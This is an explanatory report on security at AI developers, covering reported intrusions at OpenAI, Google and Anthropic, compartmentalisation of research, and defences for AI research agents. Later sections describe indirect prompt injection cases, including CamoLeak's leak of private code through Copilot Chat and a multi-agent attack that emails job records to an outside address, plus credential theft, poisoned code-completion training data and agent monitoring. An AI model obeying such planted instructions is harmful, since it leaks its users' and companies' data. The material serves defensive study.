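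Cloud operators control the buildings, the servers and often the software underneath the developer's own. A developer can limit access to 20 of its own staff and still depend on the cloud company's staff and identity system. A failure in such a system can expose many customers, as in the Storm-0558 theft, when one stolen Microsoft key opened mailboxes across many organisations. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 requirements, and said that a developer's hardware would need at least a room of its own. Confidential computing would help most in the cloud, but its weakness against physical attack is also most serious there, because the cloud company's staff can touch the machines.

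An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving software can bypass the access list. This software accepts text from strangers and runs on the same machines as the weights. If a specially written request could make it run the sender's instructions, the sender would not need an employee's account. All 1,250 servers would probably run the same software, so one undisclosed flaw could expose every copy of the weights. RAND also says that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it depends on so many other packages.

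At SL4, RAND recommends putting simple, specialised hardware between the servers and the outside world. The hardware can't run arbitrary code and passes on only requests for the model's answers and, if necessary, for training. An attacker who still got through would have to send the weights out disguised as answers. A developer could look for this by comparing the volume of text leaving the servers with the volume that customers receive and pay for. The comparison would miss an attacker who uses paid accounts and takes a little at a time, so RAND also recommends watching for unusual patterns across all users.

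## What intruders have reached inside AI laboratories

Five intrusions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have become public in enough detail to compare, and none of the public accounts mentions stolen model weights. The intruders got, or could have got, mostly knowledge held in messages, documents, code and conversations.

| Intruder | Way in | What they opened | What reportedly stayed closed | Who says so |
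|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outsider, OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Company-wide Slack channels, including details of GPT-4 | Everything else | OpenAI on the limits, people familiar with the case on GPT-4 |
| Linwei Ding, Google, until 2023 | His job | More than 500 confidential files | Not public | Prosecutors and Google; a jury convicted him |
| Hacktron AI, OpenAI, July 2026 | A public forum | Several staff accounts, information about private code | Source code and weights | Hacktron and OpenAI |
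| Cathedral Systems, Anthropic, October 2026 | Suppliers' business software | Some sales, personnel and IT systems, and Slack messages | Source code, weights and customers' chats | Cathedral on the messages, Anthropic on the rest |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 (alleged) | His job | Dozens of meetings, a confidential contract outline | Source code, weights and customer data | Prosecutors on the meetings, OpenAI on the rest; he has pleaded not guilty |

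The companies are the main source for what the intruders did not reach, and they have reason to describe the damage as small. Hacktron and Cathedral were taking part in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, so neither was trying to collect as much as possible.

### Material that every employee can open

In a November 2026 investigation of OpenAI's security, carried by NDTV and drawing on five people familiar with the company's practices, Reuters reported that an outsider hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's staff had been discussing details of GPT-4 where every colleague could read them.

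The company-wide channels are a poor place for a secret because an intruder can get in through any account, though OpenAI presents them as a limit on the damage. If each account has a one in a thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 95% at a company of 3,000 people and about 2% for a channel with 20 members.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI seems to have divided its messages more since then. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarises a July 2025 essay by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left the company, which describes separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions.

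Ding, whom Google hired in 2019, apparently needed only his own account. Reports on the 2024 charges describe him copying files, not breaking into systems. Nover, in *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets*, put the number of confidential files at more than 500. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), a roundup of news reports on the charges, says a Chinese company was paying Ding for about his last year and a half at Google. If he copied 500 files over that time, he took a little more than one per working day. The behaviour check in the earlier zero-trust example would catch someone who opens 400 documents in a day, but it would miss copying at this rate. Google had by then spent years building one of the most thorough zero-trust systems in the world, but that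 system would not have flagged a genuine employee on a genuine laptop unless its rules kept him away from files he didn't need.

Ding also avoided detection at first by copying the files' contents into a notes program and saving them in another format. RAND's file tainting at ISL4 is meant to track this kind of copying. Google discovered the theft in December 2023, after Ding had already taken the files, then interviewed him and reported him to the FBI.

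### Entry through a supplier's software

Hacktron, a security start-up, got into OpenAI through OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on software supplied by Discourse and accepted OpenAI logins. Three researchers combined a flaw in the forum software with a fault in the login arrangement and took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. They also gained the employees' access to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a code-storage service. The researchers used that connection to propose a harmless change as proof, then stopped.

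This resembles the invented case in the first section, where an intruder got from a meeting-room booking system to a research server. The shared login created a path from OpenAI's public forum to the company's code that nobody there would have planned.

Hacktron says it didn't read or download any source code. OpenAI reported "limited reads" of metadata, which is information about the code stores, not their contents. Metadata can still help a rival, since a project's name may reveal what a company is working on. It is less clear how much further the researchers could have gone. Hacktron called the potential scope "huge". Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the hijacked account was also linked to Slack and email, while The Indian Express mentions those only as services that such accounts can connect to.

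The researchers started on 23 July 2026 and were inside by the 25th. They used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to write part of the attack after an older version had failed, and did the rest themselves. A social media post reproduced by The Indian Express put the cost at under $3,000. That is well within the budget of the professional hackers whom RAND's SL2 is meant to stop, though these three were probably more skilled than most. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of Hacktron's report, but that is little evidence of how long a silent intruder would have lasted.

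Cathedral reached Anthropic by a similar route. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours. Inc. Russia, summarising the Washington Post's report, says that according to Anthropic the researchers first attacked its own software and only later turned to its suppliers' products. Because the target changed as well as the attackers, the 12 hours may reflect weak business software as much as capable agents.

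Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said Cathedral did not get into customers' messages, the models' answers, source code or weights. That list doesn't include employees' own discussions of the models, where a thief would look for algorithmic insights.

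Both companies have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers.

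Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived and says it cut off access the same day. That makes T close to zero in the formula S + f × T, so a real thief would have got the archive within reach but almost nothing written later. The boundary between Anthropic's business systems and its code also appears to have held, although the test was short.

### One repository for most of the code

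Hacktron's researchers had reached the part of OpenAI's systems that most worried some of its own staff, the single repository that held most of the company's code. A repository stores files along with a record of every change to them, and one shared by many projects is called a monorepo. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. French-Owen's essay also mentioned a "giant monorepo", according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, so the evidence for a shared repository does not come from anonymous sources alone.

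A monorepo lets an engineer change several projects at once and test them together. But GitHub normally grants read access to a whole repository, so anyone who can read one project can read them all. In the model with 20 compartments, an intruder who moves between these projects no longer crosses a boundary, so d, the chance of detecting a crossing, falls to about zero. Engineers also routinely download the repository and refresh their copies. An intruder with an engineer's account can do the same without looking odd, and each refresh brings in everybody's latest work.

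At the company in the earlier examples, an intruder who stays in one compartment for two years collects 170 documents. If 15 of the 20 compartments keep their work in one repository, an intruder with one engineer's account collects 2,550 in the same time.

The people who spoke to Reuters described OpenAI's monorepo as dense and complicated. Its size and complexity may have put off some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much code.

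OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. If so, counting documents overstates the loss. Suppose the five compartments outside the shared repository hold 70% of the company's total value. The intruder then gets 75% of the documents but only 30% of the value.

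The staff's complaint and OpenAI's reply are therefore compatible, because the staff were describing how many projects an engineer could read and OpenAI was describing where it kept its most valuable work. Only OpenAI can check how much value remains in the shared part. Keeping that value low depends on engineers recognising what is sensitive, and some insights fit in two sentences. A comment explaining why someone changed a training setting could contain one, and nobody would think to move it to a restricted repository.

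### The meeting room

The allegations against Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, are still unproven. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), the indictment charges him with intercepting oral communications, not with economic espionage or trade secret theft.

On 30 September OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, only executives and their assistants could book the room and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. Cameras recorded him near it several times. After staff installed a camera inside, it allegedly showed him checking behind the television. If the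 account is right, the booking rule did not keep an employee with a working badge out of the room.

The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports the FBI's description of what people discussed in the executive conference room, which included unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Executives need to hear about work from every part of a company, so information from its separate compartments comes together in that room. Hanssen's job in the FBI's budget unit gave him the same kind of view across compartments. The alleged recording is an example of the surveillance from inside a building that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list among the routes specific to obtaining insights.

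In a 23 November filing described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many involved "what may be trade secrets". They also said he had made AI transcripts of some recordings, uploaded at least some recordings to an online storage service, and photographed a confidential outline of a partnership with another company.

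The recordings ran to more than 160 hours, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarizes the Financial Times' reporting. If people talked throughout at 150 words a minute, that is about 1.4 million words. As plain text, it would pass through the one-megabit-per-second limit from the first section in just over a minute.

It is not clear how much of this came from the restricted room. Prosecutors cite chatbot prompts from 24 to 30 September about building a recorder, but the recordings cover the whole month. If both sets of dates are right, some of the earlier recordings were probably made with another device, and perhaps in meetings that Alfozan was entitled to attend. Prosecutors say the evidence strongly suggests that he recorded numerous meetings that he did not attend and had no right to attend.

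Alfozan also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out where OpenAI's leaders met and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to the court filing that Reuters cites, the tool led him to internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and he asked for related Slack messages.

OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what people said in its meetings, which is the subject of the charge. His lawyers call him an overcurious tinkerer, deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and say he gave investigators access to his phone. A court released him on a $1 million bond. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), prosecutors asked a judge in a motion dated 25 November to send him back into custody.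 A hearing was due on 3 December.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters said in an article carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions. The ratings fit Thiergart's outside estimate.

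A developer at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee from stealing its weights, and one below SL3 probably can't. Neither would be expected to stop a standard operation by a leading state agency, which is what SL4 is for.

RAND's SLs concern weights, so even an accurate rating would not describe how well either company protects its research. The five cases are better evidence on that, and they suggest a lower level, at least for some material. At ISL1 any employee can open any research repository, which is close to what staff told Reuters about OpenAI's shared code. OpenAI also describes separate repositories with strict access controls, which sound more like ISL2 or ISL3. A company can protect different material at different levels, and an intruder looking for insights will start with the least protected material.

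Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models, even though employees often modified them. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. It reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. After Reuters asked for comment in November, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

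## AI research agents that can see across compartments

Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about OpenAI's executives, and AI developers now use similar tools for much of their own research. An AI research agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code or experiments with its own or a user's permissions. It may work with code repositories, computing clusters, chat channels and design documents. A company that connects one agent to all of these gives it wider access than almost any employee has, even if the company divides its staff into compartments.

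Most of the spies in the intelligence cases crossed compartments through a broad job, a shared database or an administrator's account. An AI research agent connected to many compartments offers an intruder much the same access, because anyone who takes over one of its sessions or steals one of its credentials can read whatever the agent is allowed to read.

An agent also saves the intruder time. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read a document and decide whether it matters. At the company in the earlier examples, 3,400 documents would take that person about 14 working weeks. An agent that needs ten seconds per document would finish in under ten hours, and 30 agents working in parallel would finish in about 19 minutes. The agent could then return only the few sentences the intruder wants, which is too little text for a limit on outgoing traffic to stop.

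Checks on behaviour also become less useful. In the zero-trust example, reading 400 documents a day would give away a hijacked account, but an agent could read that many in its normal work. A persistent intruder could also ask the agent the same question each month and collect only what was new and valuable.

### How many agents there are

Anthropic said that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents made more than a billion decisions that month, an average of about one per agent every 80 seconds.

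Running 30,000 agents for a year makes about 11 million agent-days. If an intruder had a one in a million chance of taking over any given agent on any given day (a figure invented for illustration), the company should expect about 11 takeovers a year. A company with this many agents can't count on preventing every takeover, so it needs to limit what each agent can open.

People can check very little of this activity themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic examines every action before it runs and blocked about one in 47,000 in August, more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to people.

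### Three ways to misuse an agent

An intruder with a stolen employee account can question an internal assistant as that employee. If the assistant looks things up with the employee's own permissions, the intruder can search faster but can't reach any new documents. If the assistant has its own account with access to everything, the intruder can ask about any compartment using just the meeting-room contractor's login. Security engineers call a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it a "confused deputy".

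An attacker can redirect an agent with hostile text, without stealing an account. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, so instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a bug report can change what the agent does next. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. To steal data this way, the attacker has to put the text where the agent will read it and needs a way to get the results out, such as an email the agent can send. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 case called CamoLeak, in which researchers used this method to make GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, leak source code and secrets from users' private repositories, including keys to Amazon's cloud service.

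An intruder can also steal the agent's own credentials. The agent needs keys or tokens to log in to repositories and clusters, and these may end up in a settings file, a log or a machine's memory. An intruder who copies them can use them directly, bypassing any safeguard in the agent's software. Security keys don't protect these credentials because they belong to a program, like the four that Cloudflare overlooked.

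Much of the research knowledge is stored in services that agents commonly use. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

### RAND's warning about internal tools

An internal AI tool can leak compartmented material even when nobody attacks it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research automation systems with broad access might show such material to unauthorised users. Security practitioners at leading AI developers told RAND that this was a growing concern. They foresee this risk, and the study's examples are demonstrations by outside researchers.

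Suppose an engineer at RAND's invented company works in SUMMIT, the data team's compartment. The engineer starts to write a function, and the coding assistant completes it with settings from the secret training recipe in another compartment, ALPINE. The engineer never opened an ALPINE file and may not recognise the settings as secret. ALPINE's logs would show only the assistant reading files as usual. An intruder using the engineer's account would see the same suggestion.

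The assistant may have found the settings by searching ALPINE's code when the engineer began typing, in which case the company can fix the problem by restricting the search. But if the company trained the assistant on ALPINE's code, the settings may be in the model's weights, and an access list can't withhold them from only some users. At ISL2, RAND therefore wants a company to review any plan to train a model on documents that contain insights, and to use the resulting model only within the same security boundary. At ISL4, developers working with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that run on another company's cloud.

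Training on code also brings in hostile text. In a 2021 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, files planted in the training data led code-completion tools to suggest weak encryption in chosen contexts, without reducing the tools' overall accuracy.

### Limiting what each agent can open

A company can start by giving each agent a new identity for every task. If thousands of agents share one account, all their activity appears in the log under one user, and nobody can cut off a hijacked session without stopping all the others. With separate identities, the company can trace each document an agent opens to a task and the person who started it.

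An agent should be able to open only the documents that its user may open and its task needs. Suppose Dr Chen, the data researcher in RAND's example, may open 170 documents and asks an agent to summarise 15 of them. An intruder who hijacks that session gets at most 15 documents, compared with up to 3,400 if the agent uses an account that can open everything.

When one agent hands part of its work to another, the second must not get wider permissions than the first. An agent that runs on a schedule has no requesting user, so the company has to name an owner whose permissions apply. When someone asks an agent a question in a group chat, everyone in the chat sees the answer, so the agent should use only information that every member is allowed to see.

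Search indexes need the same limits. To answer quickly, an assistant usually searches an index of passages copied from documents in advance. If the indexing program can read everything and the search system doesn't check permissions, the index becomes an unprotected copy of every compartment. A company can keep a separate index for each compartment, or check each result against the current access list before passing it to the model. Checking afterwards is too late, because the model may already have used the passage in its answer. If the index updates its access lists only at night, someone who leaves a compartment in the morning could still search it for the rest of the day.

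A company could also run separate agents for each compartment, each with its own index and keys. Even then, the platform that starts the agents and issues their identities belongs to the shared administration layer, so an intruder who takes control of that platform gains access to every compartment.

RAND's ISL3 requires administrators to use short-lived credentials limited to a recorded purpose, such as a support ticket. Such credentials suit agents better than people, because a program can request a new one for every task, which a person would find tedious. An agent's credentials, like a person's, still need narrow permissions to protect the archive.

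| Defence | Stolen account asks the assistant | Hostile text redirects the agent | Thief takes the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for each agent and task | Helps trace what the intruder saw | Lets staff stop one session | Lets staff cancel one credential |
| Permissions no wider than the user's | Limits the loss to that user's documents | Same | Same, if the credential carries the limit |
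| Index that respects access lists | Same | Same | Helps only if the index checks the credential |
| Labels that follow data | Little, if the user may read the data | Can block sending it elsewhere | None |
| Separate agents for each compartment | Limits the loss to the user's compartments | Limits the loss to one compartment | Limits the loss to one compartment |
| Short-lived credentials | Little | Little | Ends the access soon |

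Narrow permissions also make monitoring more useful. An agent that routinely works across compartments would constantly set off RAND's alert for unusual copying between them. Staff would probably exempt the agent, and the alert would then miss copying by an intruder who used it.

### A summary of two compartments

Permissions determine what an agent can open, but the agent can still pass material to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Labels that stay attached to data address this problem and extend the rules of Bell and LaPadula to AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One lists the people who may read it, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. Ordinary software checks the labels before each action, so the check doesn't depend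 on the model's judgement.

Suppose three people are on ALPINE's access list, Asif, Bruna and Dana, and three are on SUMMIT's, Bruna, Chen and Dana. Dana, the research director, asks an agent to summarise ALPINE's training recipe and SUMMIT's data plan on one page. The agent works with Dana's permissions, so it can open both documents. Only people on both lists may read text derived from both:

{Asif, Bruna, Dana} ∩ {Bruna, Chen, Dana} = {Bruna, Dana}

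The summary's label is therefore (Restricted, {ALPINE, SUMMIT}). The set of compartments grows with each source, and the set of readers shrinks.

| Dana asks the agent to | Who would read the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the summary on her screen | Dana | Allowed |
| Email it to Bruna | Bruna | Allowed |
| Post it in SUMMIT's chat channel | Bruna, Chen and Dana | Blocked, because Chen isn't on ALPINE's list |
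| Send it to a supplier | The supplier's staff | Blocked |

If Chen asked for the same summary, the agent would use her permissions and could open only the data plan. Everyone on SUMMIT's list could read that summary.

FIDES applies the label to the entire page, including any sentence that draws only on the data plan, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used. Costa and colleagues mention newer methods that try to identify the relevant inputs and regenerate the answer from those alone, which could justify a less strict label.

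Almost nobody has access to every compartment covered by a summary that draws on several. Suppose a company has 200 researchers and each compartment's access list contains 20 of them, chosen independently. On average, two people could read a summary of two compartments. For three compartments the average is 0.2, so usually only directors with special access could read the summary.

Labels also spread within a session. If Dana next asked the same agent to correct a notice to all staff, the corrected notice would get the summary's label, and the agent couldn't send it. She could avoid this by starting a new session. FIDES reduces the problem by storing restricted text under a name, so that the model planning the work can pass the text on without reading it. If the plan depends on something in the text, a second model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

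A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a company might let people outside the compartment see it. But ten such answers could identify one recipe among 1,000, as ten summaries could in the example of Chen's recipe. The company would have to limit the number of answers as well as their length.

Costa and colleagues claim only that FIDES stops restricted data from flowing directly to the wrong reader. An observer might still learn something from the agent's actions, for instance if it books a meeting with a chip supplier only when the recipe calls for more chips. FIDES also treats the user's instructions as trustworthy, so an intruder in Dana's account would receive the same summary she would.

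### What the experiments found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded with suitable policies switched on, but practical attacks worked against every design they tested, including FIDES, when the checks were off.

With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery made it 6.3% less useful than a simple agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the simple agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. A simple agent loses permission to act once it has read untrusted text, while FIDES can keep that text out of the planning model's view. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and newer models may do better.

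The AgentDojo benchmark has a flaw that can make any defence look worse. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instruction has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could finish the task. In that study's tests with GPT-4o, the agent completed 61% of tasks under attack with no defence, and 32% with a filter designed to detect planted instructions. The benchmark caused some of the failures, but the filter probably caused much of the drop.

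In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied a stricter design called CaMeL. It builds on the programmer Willison's proposal to split the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Planted text can distort a summary or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

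Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents may not be safe together even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. A second agent fetches the records from a database, where somebody has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent trusts the whole request, so it emails the records as well.

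A company with one agent per compartment and a coordinator above them could have the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by separating the messages between agents into trusted instructions and untrusted data. The software that runs the program enforces the separation, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the untrusted data.

The attack tests used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attempts for each of five models under each kind of protection. The usefulness tests used a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, with 112 tasks and no planted attacks, so AgentDojo's flaw doesn't affect those results.

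| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Drop in tasks completed, five models | Drop for the two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | | |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| CaMeL plus separated messages | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14 points |

A patient attacker can plant many texts, so even a low success rate per text matters. If each text succeeds independently, ten texts give at least one success 75% of the time without protection (12.9% per text) and 2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent (0.2% per text). With a hundred texts, the chance of at least one success with CaMeL on each agent rises to 18%. This is a reason to protect the messages too, even though the step from 0.2% to 0.0% looks small.

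Results also varied widely between models around the 12.9% average. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in larger tests. Even after 949 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

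None of their tests switched on rules about who may read what, so the results show that planted text couldn't change an agent's plan, but not that the agent would keep ALPINE's material from SUMMIT. A company needs labels that record who may read data as well as whether the data is trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such defences, describes a related system, Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of an action, such as the recipient of a message.

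### Whether a narrow agent is still worth having

The argument for wide access is that an agent, unlike a person, can search a company's entire research record and notice that a method one team abandoned would solve another team's problem. The 9/11 Commission made a similar case for sharing information. An agent limited to Chen's permissions can save her time, but it can't tell her anything she couldn't have found herself. Constant approval requests would also take up much of the time saved, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm too many actions get tired of checking them.

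Agents seem to be valuable for research. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of its agent Codex, although OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew.

The argument for narrow permissions is that most of this work doesn't need wide access. An agent that fixes a bug, starts an experiment or plots its results needs only one project's files. OpenAI's record is a correlation with the use of agents, and doesn't show whether agents with access to many projects helped more than agents with access to one. The experiments also suggest that the performance lost to strict controls depends on the design and the model. FIDES completed tasks that a simple agent failed under the same kind of checks. With CaMeL, the two strongest models lost about 13 points,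 compared with an average of almost 22 for all five.

However, those experiments measured the losses from defending against hostile text, not the value of an agent that can connect two compartments, which is what the two sides disagree about. Narrow permissions greatly reduce an agent's value if such connections produce a large share of it, but have little effect if the connections are rare.

A company could give ordinary agents only the files their tasks need and reserve a few widely connected agents for the handful of people who already have access to many compartments. Those few agents should read no text from outside the company and send answers only to the person who asked. For everyone else, a search tool could report that another team has relevant work and name the person to ask, without showing the work. An intruder would still learn which compartments to try next, but the compartment's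 owner would decide whether to share anything and would know who had asked.

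## What compartments cost in research speed

An AI agent or a person limited to one compartment can't connect its contents with those of another. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had to decide how many such connections to give up. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it from 1942, called compartments "the very heart of security". He applied need-to-know strictly and believed this also sped up the work, because it made people "stick to their knitting".

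Robert Oppenheimer won an exception to the compartment rules for the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, which he directed. Scientists there could discuss any part of the bomb's design with one another, and they met for a colloquium on all of the laboratory's work. In return, they lived on an isolated site where army censors read their mail, so Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how Groves's rule caused trouble at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A visiting colleague found staff there storing enriched uranium in dangerous quantities. They knew roughly how much a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. Feynman had to go there and explain.

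In the other case, army technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the work was for. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they finished nine in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They had also gained practice and reorganised their work, so learning the purpose probably accounts for only part of the gain.

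Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, thought that compartments had delayed the bomb. He objected to secrecy between colleagues, although in 1939 and 1940 he had urged physicists to hide their results from Germany. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, quotes a description of him as "the leading apostle of secrecy". After the war, Szilard told Congress that the project could have recognised about 18 months earlier that it could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the necessary facts had been known, but in different compartments. Nobody can test that estimate, and Szilard's quarrels with Groves throughout the war may have influenced it.

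Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, spied from inside the open part of the project. He began passing secrets to Moscow in 1941, reached Los Alamos in August 1944, and in 1945 gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that he and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

This happens to match Szilard's estimate of the delay compartments had caused. But stricter compartments inside Los Alamos would have stopped only part of what Fuchs took, because he was working on the bomb's central problem, how to compress plutonium with explosives. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made parts for the same experiments, could give the Soviets little more than rough sketches.

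### Six costs, and which of them leave a record

Compartments can slow research in at least six ways, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Cost | Record that would show it | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Times of requests and answers | Questions that nobody bothered to ask |
| Duplicated work | Experiment logs, compared by someone cleared for both compartments | Repeated thinking that never led to an experiment |
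| Missed combinations of ideas | Almost none | The ideas themselves |
| Hiring and morale | Rejected offers, resignations | People who never applied |
| Engineers moved to security | Staff lists | What they would otherwise have built |
| Slower tools | Time taken for the same task with and without the tool | Projects that people dropped because the tool was missing |

The staff time spent on approvals is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers, each of whom sends two questions a week to another compartment. At RAND's ISL4, an answer needs an author and two approvers. If the three spend a total of 90 minutes on each answer, that takes 1,500 hours a week, the working time of about 43 people, or 9% of the researchers. If a manager writes a 15-minute summary instead, as at ISL2, it takes the working time of about seven people. The people who asked also have to wait, but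 they can usually do something else in the meantime.

Compartments may slow research most by keeping people from combining techniques, and this effect is the hardest to see. A company with 100 techniques has 4,950 possible pairs to try. If it splits the techniques into ten compartments of ten, only 450 pairs (9%) have both techniques in the same compartment. Dividing the knowledge therefore reduces what researchers can combine by about as much as it reduces what a thief can take.

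Useful pairs are not spread evenly, though. If a company draws its boundaries so that three-quarters of these pairs fall inside one compartment, it risks missing only the remaining quarter, and directors who belong to several compartments will notice some of those.

How much the restrictions hurt hiring depends on how far they reach into people's lives. According to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture partly to attract staff, because the field grew out of universities where people discussed their work freely. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have staff get approval for foreign travel and report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At ISL5, a developer would limit certain insights to people cleared by one government, and might house staff on site, as Los Alamos did. The clearance rule alone would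 exclude many researchers, since American AI developers employ many foreign nationals.

### What economists have measured

Most economic evidence about secrecy concerns restrictions between organisations. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime programme under which the American patent office ordered inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors under these orders could not publish their inventions or receive patents. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders together in November 1945, so the secrecy could have lasted from a few months to five years for applications filed between 1940 and 1945, depending on the filing date.

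Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He compared secret patents with others from the same technical field and year, then checked how the gap in citations changed with the filing date. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. By a separate estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations.

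Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, which suggests that secrecy delayed later work rather than permanently suppressing the ideas. He found no detectable effect on whether a patent was heavily cited, so the most influential inventions may have been less affected.

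Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable effect. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, especially military suppliers, which resembles admitting someone to a compartment. This suggests that compartments may slow research less if they admit people quickly, but these firms also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not explain the difference.

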